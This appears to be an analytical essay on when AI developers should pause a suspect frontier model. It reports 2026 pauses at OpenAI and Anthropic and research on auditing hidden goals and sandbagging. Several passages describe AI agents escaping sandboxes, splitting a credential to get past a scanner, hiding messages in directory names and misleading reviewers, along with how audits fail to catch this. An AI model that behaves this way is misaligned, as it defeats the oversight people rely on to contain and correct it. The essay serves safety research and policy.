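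Cutting off communication among copies prevents them from sharing discoveries and dividing up work. OpenAI thinks its agents were far more capable together than any one of them would have been alone. But each copy can still do harm by itself, and copies of one model may make the same choice without communicating. A ban on communication is also hard to enforce. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the software service that its agents had been using as a message board, which happened to erase their messages. By July 8 the agents had a new board, with messages encoded in directory names.

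Companies can also stop testing, since the break-ins at both companies happened during tests. But they would then stop learning how a suspect model behaves, so a halt to testing makes most sense as a short break to repair the test environment.

### Why stopping a release does little

A company might withhold its best model from customers but still let it work on the next one. Customers would be safer, but the successor would arrive at about the same time, and the model would have as much opportunity as before to pass on its goals. The successor might even arrive sooner, because the company could do research on the chips that would have served customers, although it would also lose revenue that could have paid for more chips.

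The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing by when developers build AIs above a given level of capability, not when they release them. In discussing hacking, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that a misaligned model could take harmful actions during internal development as well as after release. For models at the Critical level of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI requires safeguards during development even if it doesn't plan to release the models.

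In 2026, models contributed heavily to research but did not build their successors alone. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August AI agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Very little of their output was high-level planning, and people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A company can use a model for this work without selling it.

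On September 28, OpenAI halted the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers voiced safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. This resembles the trigger in AI 2027 more closely than most of the year's pauses do, because staff were worried about the model's conduct. But OpenAI stopped only the release and kept the base model (the network produced by initial training) for further training. The same decision would have changed nothing at OpenBrain, which was already keeping Agent-4 internal.

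Returning to the base model may still be a sensible remedy. If the unauthorised behaviour came from RL training, a new round with better tasks and scoring could avoid it, but the behaviour will probably come back if OpenAI reuses the tasks that caused it.

### The pauses of 2026

Counting related halts separately, OpenAI and Anthropic announced at least ten pauses or delays between July and November.

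| Developer and date | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, disclosed July 20 | A model built for long tasks got around its restrictions | Internal deployment of that model | Further training and testing of the model | Undisclosed; it ended several weeks before July 20 | New monitoring missed only minor misbehaviour in replayed tasks |
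| OpenAI, from July 20 | Hugging Face attack | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | Work without those tools | Varied by type of work | Separate clearance for each type of work |
| OpenAI, announced August 18 | Hugging Face attack; possible Critical hacking ability in Astra | RL training on the latest models meant for release | Other research under stricter controls | Two weeks | Stronger research security and wider monitoring |
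| OpenAI, until August 28 | The same | Its largest planned frontier RL run | Smaller training runs and tests | Start date undisclosed | New safety and security requirements in place |
| OpenAI, from August 7 | Possible Critical hacking ability in Astra | Astra work that fell short of stricter security rules | Astra work that met the rules; other models | Varied; much was still on hold on August 18 | Move to a more secure environment |
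| OpenAI, September 20 | An agent in training reached the internet | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | ChatGPT and other public services | 11 days | Security tests, repairs, better monitoring and shutdown systems |
| OpenAI, September 28 | Researchers' concerns; unauthorised behaviour | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Further training from its base model | Open-ended | A better balance between capability and unauthorised behaviour |
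| Anthropic, from late July | Models broke into real systems during tests | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones | Customers' use of models with safeguards | About a month at most | Better isolation, explicit limits in prompts, live monitoring |
| Anthropic, disclosed August 31 | The same | High-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Lower-risk RL training | Several weeks; some were still paused on August 31 | New monitoring software or human review |
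| Anthropic, November | No incident; a higher standard for the next model | Initial training of the next model | Releases of other models | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |

The September halt came closest to a general stop. It began on September 20, the date OpenAI had already given for the incident behind it. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced Model Training After Security Overhaul* quotes OpenAI's October post as saying that RL training and internal use of its frontier models resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. Some wire reports misdated the incident to September 2.

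On that day, an agent with an information-search task got past a network filter and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI lifted its general halt after 11 days but said it would not restart the affected training run, even though the scoring already penalised such escapes. It planned a new run with more alignment training instead.

The triggers in the table are of different kinds. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the August 7 restrictions concerned Astra's hacking ability. A model can be a very capable hacker without being misaligned.

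OpenAI's clearest response to misalignment alone was the earliest one in the table. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work by itself for very long periods. In one test, the model was told to post results only to the company's internal chat, but it followed the benchmark's instructions to submit them to a public website. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated computer meant to contain it, and then published its results. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so it split the credential into two pieces and put them back together later, stating openly that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

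OpenAI then suspended internal deployment, built tests from these failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. When staff replayed earlier tasks in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. One was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, and it did no harm only because it timed out. The low-severity rating seems a little too lenient for that command. But OpenAI restored only limited access, and it reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

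Anthropic made two earlier corrections that didn't look much like pauses. One came in February, after it noticed that a version of Mythos Preview was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to score well for honesty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company discarded three days of RL training and resumed from a point before the model had learned these habits. A rollback can therefore remove something the model has learned, which a pause can't do by itself.

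In April, Anthropic stopped all changes for about a month to its production RL environments, the tasks and scoring rules it trains models on. It had been producing new environments faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 percent of those in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and reinstated them only after fixing them. Some flawed environments still got through later, in some cases because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

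Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the summer's changes of pace "a good first step" in an interview for *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). He wanted pacing that others could predict and verify.

Outsiders can't verify the delay Anthropic announced in November. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the training begin. It also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October 26 stock market filing. The filing said the delay was meant to protect the model's weights from theft, and Amodei's essay a month later added better alignment as a purpose. Both accounts could be true, but together they make the delay weaker evidence of how the company would respond to a suspect model.

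Anthropic has also withheld new frontier models from the public and postponed the full internal deployment of one, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Only the internal postponement would limit a model's influence on its successor, and postponing full deployment may still allow some internal use.

### Where the computing power goes

When a company restricts one model, its researchers can move their chips to other models. OpenAI measured this shift after it restricted Astra on August 7. In the following week, the computing power assigned to reinforcement learning work with Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. The amount for other classes of models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that the other classes had been using about three times as much computing power as Astra-class models,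 and that the total fell by about 2 percent.

OpenAI's shutdown in July slowed RL work more broadly, because researchers could not avoid it just by choosing another model. On July 20, the company temporarily closed the service that training runs used to execute code, then restored it with heavy restrictions. RL computing fell sharply while teams rebuilt their work to fit the new rules.

If a pause is meant to keep one suspect model from doing harm, the company loses little by moving chips to other models, provided they don't have the same fault. Staff would need to check this, because models from one company often share training methods. If the pause is meant to give the company more time before a much more capable AI arrives, moving the chips could defeat most of its purpose.

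Substitute experiments probably wouldn't cancel out the whole slowdown, since researchers presumably get less from them, or they would have chosen them in the first place. The measurements also cover only one week, and the baseline was unusual because most Astra-class RL work between July 20 and August 6 had been for testing safety and security improvements. Still, a company that wants to slow down should report how much computing power it uses for all frontier research, because a steep drop for one model can leave the total almost unchanged.

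### When the suspect model still writes research code

A company that finds signs of misalignment in its best model might stop training the model but let it continue to write research code. Whether this counts as a pause depends on whether a pause covers using the model as well as training it.

Stopping training meets the definition of a narrow pause. Further training can no longer make the model more capable or better at hiding misalignment, and researchers can study a version that doesn't change. If the company's main worry is what another month of training would do, then training is the right activity to stop.

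Most takeover scenarios are about what a model can do with the abilities it already has. In AI 2027, Agent-4 didn't need more training to design Agent-5. A model that writes its successor's training code, prepares the data or grades the tests keeps that influence after the company stops training it. Pausing only the model's training leaves its most dangerous use in place, but a committee that hears this called a pause could easily believe it has dealt with the problem.

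OpenAI did roughly the reverse with its model for long tasks, which it withdrew from internal use but kept training. That order is better for a model suspected of influencing its successor, because it removes the model's access at once. Before using the model for research again, the company would still need evidence that the extra training had fixed the fault rather than hidden it.

Checking all the code would help the company in the example guard against obvious sabotage. But if agents run for three times as many hours as people work, people can't read everything closely and still do their own jobs. The company would have to rely on other models for much of the checking, and a weaker model might miss a subtle flaw that a stronger one had planted.

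Anthropic waits 14 days before letting a new model help develop its successors, except on safety work. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt. Even if everyone is honest, safety work is hard to separate from other development work. For example, code that makes training experiments run twice as fast helps both alignment researchers and the team building the next model.

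A stricter rule would bar the suspect model from writing any code that a successor's training, data or tests will rely on, whatever the purpose of the original project. Researchers could still study the model by letting it write code in an isolated environment. The rule would be burdensome because research teams share a lot of software, but it would leave a suspect model far fewer ways to influence its successor.

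Even that rule covers only new code. If the model has been writing research software for three months when the first warning appears, its code may already be in the systems that will train the next model. The company would have to inspect that code, replace it, or return to a version from before the model started. Anthropic could undo three days of training in February because it had saved an earlier version and knew roughly when the bad behavior began. A company can do the same with research code only if it has records of which model wrote which parts.

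## What can be learned about a suspect model in a short pause

A company that has stopped using a suspect model still has to decide what to do with it. The chance that a pause would prevent the disaster, e in the earlier calculation, depends largely on what staff learn before work resumes. If they restart the model without understanding it any better, the pause will only have postponed the danger.

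Investigators need to know whether the model is misaligned, what caused the misalignment, and how to fix it. METR's advice on investigating incidents, as summarised by The Decoder, treats the first two as separate tasks. Investigators can establish what happened, including whether the agents tried to deceive anyone, before they find the root cause. Those findings can justify keeping the model switched off, but a company that doesn't yet know the cause risks building the same fault into the replacement.

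As a rough guide, pauses of different lengths might buy the following.

| Length of pause | Is the model misaligned? | Why? | How can staff fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days | Repeated tests; a first search of the logs | A list of suspect training tasks | Return to an earlier version, if the fault is recent and its source known |
| Weeks | Audits by several teams; a good account of open misbehaviour | A likely cause; small training runs to test it | Candidate fixes for faults that staff can already measure |
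| Months | Better odds of finding a hidden goal, but no assurance | Full training runs with and without the suspected cause | Some evidence on whether a fix survives further training |

These estimates assume that the company has good records and that the model can no longer alter them.

### Questioning frozen copies

In AI 2027, OpenBrain exposes Agent-4 by questioning isolated versions of it until they contradict one another. A real company would save copies of its model from several dates and run each on a machine with no connection to the others. Staff would ask every copy the same questions about work the model had done, ask for details that a lying model would have to invent, and compare the answers with each other and with the logs.

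This takes only days, but the answers would be harder to interpret than they are in the story. A present-day model usually knows about a past task only if someone shows it the records. Without them it may give a plausible but false answer, and it can make mistakes even with them. One of the AI agents that helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack reported several nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Honest copies will therefore sometimes contradict each other, and staff need to put the same questions to a model they trust to learn how often that happens. Agreement is also weak evidence that an answer is true, because two identical copies can give the same false answer without coordinating.

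Direct questions work especially badly on a model that has learned to conceal something. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. They then trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the investigator could only hold ordinary conversations with the model, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5 percent of runs.

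The investigator succeeded more often when it avoided the situations in which the model had practised its denials. A chat model normally writes the assistant's side of a conversation. The researchers instead made the suspect model either continue plain text or write the user's side, starting from many varied openings that a helper model had prepared. The success rate rose to 58 percent when the model continued plain text and to 53 percent when it wrote the user's side.

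For example, when the model that favoured Anthropic's staff had to write the user's messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then checked how the model treated people from other companies. On two versions of the model, the investigator found the favouritism in 29 of 32 runs this way, but rarely through conversation alone.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool worked more than 80 percent of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. Other models had learned it from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. On these, the average success rate was 22 percent, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. A company that suspects its model won't know which group the model resembles.

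The investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and its runs were short, so a company with weeks to investigate could probably do better. But every model in AuditBench had a hidden behavior, so the success rates don't measure how often the same methods would wrongly report one in a model that has none.

### Looking inside the model

Staff can also read a model's internal activity. To build a deception probe, they record this activity while the model gives answers they know to be honest or dishonest, then fit a simple classifier that separates the two. They run the classifier on the suspect work and see where it triggers. Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks the activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic.

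These tools were of limited help in AuditBench. They raised the investigator's success rate from 40 to 47 percent on the easiest models, but lowered it by an average of three or four points on models with the stronger training against confessing.

One reason was that the investigator often failed to see what the evidence meant. In one case, the model's hidden behaviour was to write the expected answers into programs for impossible coding problems and present the programs as complete solutions. The autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a strong clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easier than coming up with the right one.

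That is encouraging for a company that pauses because of an internal memo, since its staff begin with a hypothesis and don't have to search through every goal a model might have. But they may look only for what they already suspect. In AuditBench, investigators that read summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool, questioned the model about a third as often as usual. Half of these investigators used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, and some missed behaviours they would normally have found.

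### A week spent looking for sandbaggers

The British government's AI Security Institute ran a more realistic test, because it included models that were not misbehaving. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game between two teams. The red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and the blue team of three or four people had to work out which ones. The blue team had 160 person-hours for the first phase, or roughly a working week for each member.

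One sandbagger, Cedar, imitated a much weaker model on most tests unless it saw a password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when the list of available tools had the usual four-space indentation. To draw suspicion onto models that weren't sandbagging, the red team gave two of them strange habits. One overused double negatives, and the other switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning.

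In the first phase, the blue team read transcripts, tried different prompts and used deception probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three innocent models and cleared Cedar, which was not innocent, writing that "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The probes were a somewhat better guide than the transcripts, but the double negatives also set them off, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

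The second phase gave the team another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. This allows a direct test for sandbagging:

1. Measure the model's score on a set of hard questions.
2. Train the model on one correct worked answer.
3. Measure the score again on other questions of the same kind.

A single example can't teach much chemistry or programming, so a large jump in performance suggests that the model already had the ability. This test exposed Cedar and reduced the team's suspicion of one innocent model. But the team also became less sure about Oak, which it had rightly suspected. It finished with two correct answers out of five.

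Lack of time explains some of the team's mistakes. The team never trained Oak on a hacking challenge, and later analysis suggests that doing so would probably have caught it. The analysis also suggests that the team could have cleared a second innocent model. Some false alarms would have been hard to avoid even then, because training on one example sometimes raised the scores of innocent models too.

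The game also gives a rough idea of how informative an alarm from such a team is. After the second phase, the team still strongly suspected one of the two sandbaggers and two of the three innocent models. Alarms were therefore more common for innocent models than for sandbaggers, a likelihood ratio below 1. Five models are far too few to estimate the ratio reliably, and the red team had chosen the innocent models' habits to fool the testers, which wouldn't happen in an ordinary company. But a committee told that a week of testing found nothing, or that it confirmed their fears, should first ask how the same testers perform on models whose status is known.

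A company that only needs to know how capable its model is can sometimes train it first and measure afterwards, without determining whether it is sandbagging. Training on one correct example restored full performance in both sandbaggers, whether or not the blue team had identified them. The company would still not know why the model had held back.

Adding noise to a model, the method that first raises suspicion of Agent-4 in AI 2027, is less well tested. Taylor and colleagues tried it only after the game, when they already knew which models were which. It showed some promise, but they found no strong evidence that the blue team would have won with it.

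### Goals that nobody planted

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) had a more encouraging result. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was scored and to conceal that this was its objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four teams that weren't told the objective discovered it. But the exercise included no models without a hidden objective, so it didn't test whether the teams would wrongly flag one.

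A planted goal may also be easier to find than one that arises naturally. Researchers usually plant a goal with a short burst of training on a single theme, which changes a small part of the model in ways that interpretability tools can often detect. They can also compare the model before and after this training. A goal that develops over months of RL training on thousands of different tasks may be spread across many changes, most of them harmless, and may not be something an investigator could guess and state in one sentence.

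But planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. The red team in the British game directly trained its sandbaggers to underperform, so they didn't need to reason about it and their written reasoning contained nothing incriminating. A model that developed the habit by itself might reason about it in writing, as OpenAI's agents did when they planned the attack on Hugging Face. Auditors would probably do worse than in the experiments against a natural goal that the model keeps out of its written reasoning, and better if the model writes about the goal there.

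### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what outsiders can learn in days when the agents do write out their reasoning. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They had access to the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the full reasoning, and they talked with nine researchers. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, mostly about what the agents did and why the agents thought they were doing it.

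The original plan was for a single two-day visit, which would have produced a much poorer account. On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third, they received nearly 1,200 transcripts selected only because the agents had used the message board. They also learned on that visit that a word that kept appearing in the messages was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. They had previously thought it was the name of a phase in the agents' project.

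The investigators had more difficulty with the amount of material than with access to it. Many transcripts were several million tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one transcript and more than thirty working years to read them all. So the investigators gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and spent about $400,000 on computing in six days. The copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which people then had to check.

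The checks found serious mistakes. One copy left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Others tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. When an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a harmless one, the analysis did not clearly identify this as deceptive. Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators.

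In a case of real scheming, this would be the weakest point of the method. A company could reduce the risk by having an older model, or one from another developer, read a sample of the same records, and then closely examining any places where the two accounts differ. METR used a similar spot check to test whether its transcripts were complete. It picked 100 messages at random, looked for the action that had produced each, and concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.

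The investigators could not question the main model or run new tests on it, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. That was a sensible way to contain a model that had just broken into another company, but it ruled out the most informative experiments. For example, nobody could test whether the model would still try to cheat on a task it could finish honestly. A company that pauses to learn about a model should keep a frozen copy of it on isolated machines where a few people can still test it.

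Within these limits, six days were enough to establish what had happened in one week of July, largely because the agents had made little effort to hide from people.

### Eleven days of repairs

OpenAI used its September halt mainly to learn about the computers that were supposed to contain its models. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to a statement quoted by Asianet Newsable, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the setup of OpenAI's own services, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened the restrictions before it resumed training.

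The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying fault in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. The halt therefore benefited people with no connection to OpenAI.

The company found and fixed an impressive amount in 11 days. The work suited a short pause because it is clear whether an agent has got out, and staff can repeat the attempt after each repair. In the earlier formulas, the repairs raised s, the share of disasters that safeguards would prevent, but they provided little information about p, the chance that the model is dangerous.

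OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. Harder routes may still exist, and the finding depends on how hard the testing agents tried. An agent that was sandbagging would report fewer routes than it could find, and the British game suggests that its supervisors might not notice. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review over the summer had found weaknesses in OpenAI's oversight of its agents, and that they had not verified the fixes, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

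### Finding the cause

To find out why a model is misaligned, staff look for the earliest saved version that shows the behaviour, check what the model was being trained on just before, and list the tasks in which the behaviour earned a high score. They then repeat the training without those tasks to see whether the behaviour still appears. The earlier steps mostly involve searching records. Repeating the training takes much longer, but only this step can show that the tasks caused the behaviour.

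OpenAI completed much of the search in the five weeks after it linked its agents to the attack. OpenAI says that in May and June it had begun RL training of several new research models, one of which later drove the attack. In most tasks it meant to keep the agents apart, but in some it deliberately let them delegate work and talk to each other. One researcher told the METR team that training in collaboration might explain why agents so readily took orders from strangers on the message board. This is plausible, but the investigators had no mandate to test it.

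A company could test this by training one model with the collaborative tasks and another without them. Using smaller models would cost less, and the company could run several such experiments within a few weeks. When OpenAI kept its largest RL run on hold in August, it used smaller training runs to study how its models behaved and to check its safeguards. But some faults may appear only in large models or after long training, so finding no fault in a small run is weaker evidence than finding one.

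In a pause of several weeks, a company can therefore find a likely cause if it has kept its records and the behaviour was visible. It is much less likely to find one for a model like Agent-4, whose training rewarded success on almost every task. The fault in such a case lies in the whole approach, so there may be no faulty batch of data to find.

### Finding a fix

The most encouraging evidence about fixes comes from research at Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to correct ten known faults in other models, including flattery, deception under pressure and obedience to instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each fault. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score based on three to five tests.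 It repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

The agents found methods that significantly reduced all ten faults. The improvement carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety also had up to eight hours each to work out a method. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven faults the people covered, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

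A second experiment more closely resembled the position of a company in a pause, which may have to repair its best model with the help of a weaker one. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set brought the early version's score to 65 percent on an automated audit of all ten faults. The released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent.

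Sixty hours would fit easily into a two-week pause. But a model that has not yet had alignment training is probably easier to correct than one that has a goal to protect and can detect when it is being tested. The researchers partly accounted for this by rejecting any solution that made Opus noticeably more aware of being tested.

The agents also need a score to optimise, and none exists yet for a newly discovered fault. Staff would first have to build tests that reliably bring out the behaviour without the model recognising them as tests. They would need several tests, because when agents trained against only one, the improvement did not carry over to others. Chen and colleagues suggest developing a tool that could build such a test from a few transcripts, but for now this is a proposal.

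Some faults also take a long time to appear. OpenAI's agents organised their attack over several days, with hundreds of copies working together. If each attempt at a fix took three days to test, a six-week pause would allow 14 attempts in a row. By comparison, an agent working with half-hour training runs can make dozens of attempts in two days. Companies can run attempts in parallel, but tests with hundreds of agents would be expensive.

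The agents doing the repairs may also be untrustworthy. They cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance. In eight cases they tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve their method. None of this affected the reported methods, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents did not try very hard to escape detection. A company should not give this work to the suspect model, though in the race ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain lets Agent-4 continue doing alignment work.

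Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive long RL training on other tasks. For a model like OpenAI's, this may matter more than anything else, since it learned to cheat during RL training. The only direct way to find out is to resume training, so a company can't fully test a repair while it has stopped all training. It could begin with a small run on isolated machines. It should also keep a few tests secret from everyone working on the repair, including the AI agents, and use them only when someone proposes to restart.

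## Whether rivals would catch up, and how that risk compares

Every week that staff spend testing a repair is also a week in which a rival can catch up. The earlier formulas put the whole danger from rivals into a single number. It is easier to estimate when split into the chance that a rival takes the lead and the harm this would do. A pause then lowers the total risk when

p × d × s > q × h.

Here p is the chance that the model is misaligned, d is the chance of a catastrophe if a misaligned model stays in use, and s is now the share of that risk that the pause removes, rather than the share that safeguards prevent. On the other side of the comparison, q is now only the chance that the pause causes a rival to take the lead, and h is the added chance of catastrophe if that happens.

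Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the model is misaligned and a 50 percent chance that a misaligned model would cause a catastrophe. If a pause removes 40 percent of that risk, it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 6 percentage points (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4). Suppose the pause also has a 20 percent chance of handing the lead to a rival, which would add 20 percentage points of risk. That raises the chance of catastrophe by 4 points (0.2 × 0.2), so the company should pause. But if the pause removes only 20 percent of the risk from misalignment, the benefit falls to 3 points and the company should continue. With these invented figures, the answer changes when the pause removes about 27 percent of that risk, and nobody can estimate the share that precisely.

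People can easily set h too high if they forget that it measures only the danger added when a rival takes the lead. In the example, the company faces a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it continues and 9 percent if it pauses and keeps its lead. An h of 20 points means a 29 percent risk once the rival leads, about twice the risk of continuing with a model that the company's own staff suspect. If the rival were only as dangerous as the company would be without a pause, h would be 6 points, and pausing would not raise the total risk even if the company were certain to lose its lead. Within this formula, a pause can raise the total risk only if the rival would be more dangerous than the company continuing with its suspect model. People who fear a reckless rival may well believe that, but it becomes harder to argue as the evidence against the company's own model gets stronger.

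The formula also treats the pause as a single event, but each week of pausing shortens the lead available for a later pause, when the model may be more dangerous. The danger from the rival can change too, since the rival may find the same fault in its own model and stop, or adopt a fix that the paused company publishes. And the formula assumes that only the leading model can cause a catastrophe. If the second-place model can too, both models are dangerous whichever company leads.

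### Why close races make teams less careful

The danger a rival poses may depend on how close the race is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between zero and an upper limit μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works safely rather than causing a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 runs a 30 percent risk of disaster.

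Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards rivals, so a team with an enmity of 1 thinks losing the race is as bad as a disaster. The limit μ measures how much ability matters, and when it is large, a team gains little by cutting safety.

The model then looks for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. Suppose that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, and that one of n teams cuts its safety by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by 0.01/μ, and winning is worth safety × enmity more to it than seeing a rival succeed. But it would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it has added 0.01 to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

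safety = μ / (enmity × n),

and teams choose full safety if this comes to more than 1.

The formulas in the paper give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is 1.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a great deal, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Reducing enmity between teams always lowers the danger. With five teams that know neither their own ability nor their rivals', halving enmity cuts the risk from 60 to 20 percent.

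The less intuitive result is that knowing each other's abilities makes the race between teams more dangerous. The leading team then cuts safety just enough to discourage the runner-up from competing. Its safety level equals its lead in ability divided by enmity, capped at 1. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.9 gives a safety level of 0.9, while a lead of 0.1 gives only 0.1.

This supports the idea that a lead allows a company to be careful. It also suggests a drawback to publishing the length of a pause or the size of a lead, since a rival that knows it is close has more reason to cut corners. But a joint pause would depend on that kind of openness, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

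The model is less useful for deciding about one particular pause. In the model, teams choose their safety level once, and none of them can discover partway through that its AI may be misaligned, stop, and start again. All teams feel the same enmity towards one another, and a losing team can't cause a disaster. The paper mentions several ways to relax these assumptions, including uncertain information and a race that unfolds over time. Until someone does so with realistic figures, the percentages are useful only for comparing hypothetical races.

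### How long real leads are

Analysts can estimate a company's actual lead by comparing released models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place on the index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the typical model held it for about seven weeks. GPT-4 led for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

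A company's lead can last longer than a single model's, because the company may replace its own model at the top. But the big American developers were close together by the end of 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on the index, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the four-point gap between Google and Anthropic represents about three and a half months of progress. The margins of error overlap, so even the order of the three is uncertain.

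The gap between the United States and China is longer. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones on the index by an average of seven months, and Epoch AI puts the range at four to 14 months. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 when it came out in December 2025, and OpenAI had released a model with a slightly higher score seven and a half months earlier.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a newer DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that Epoch AI had estimated a gap of six to seven months between the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. According to the article, the gap could grow to nine months because the US government has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent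 advanced chips abroad and American companies have made their models harder to copy.

Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives a much smaller figure, a 2.7 percent gap between the two countries' best models, based on Stanford's AI Index. This need not contradict the other estimates, because a percentage doesn't measure how long the gap takes to close. If both models score near the top of a test, the last few percent may take many months of work.

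Estimates in months also have a problem, which is that they depend on the method used. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Epoch AI says the average gap was 8 points, which would take about seven months to close at 14 points a year. Part of the difference may arise because new releases raise performance in jumps. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that an analyst can compare a trailing model with the leading model just above it, the one just below it, or a smooth trend line, and that these methods give different answers.

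None of the estimates covers unreleased models, such as the Model 2 that Anthropic uses internally. A company that seems to be three months behind may have a model in training that matches the leader's, so a company deciding whether to pause could badly overestimate or underestimate its lead.

### Which rival would take over

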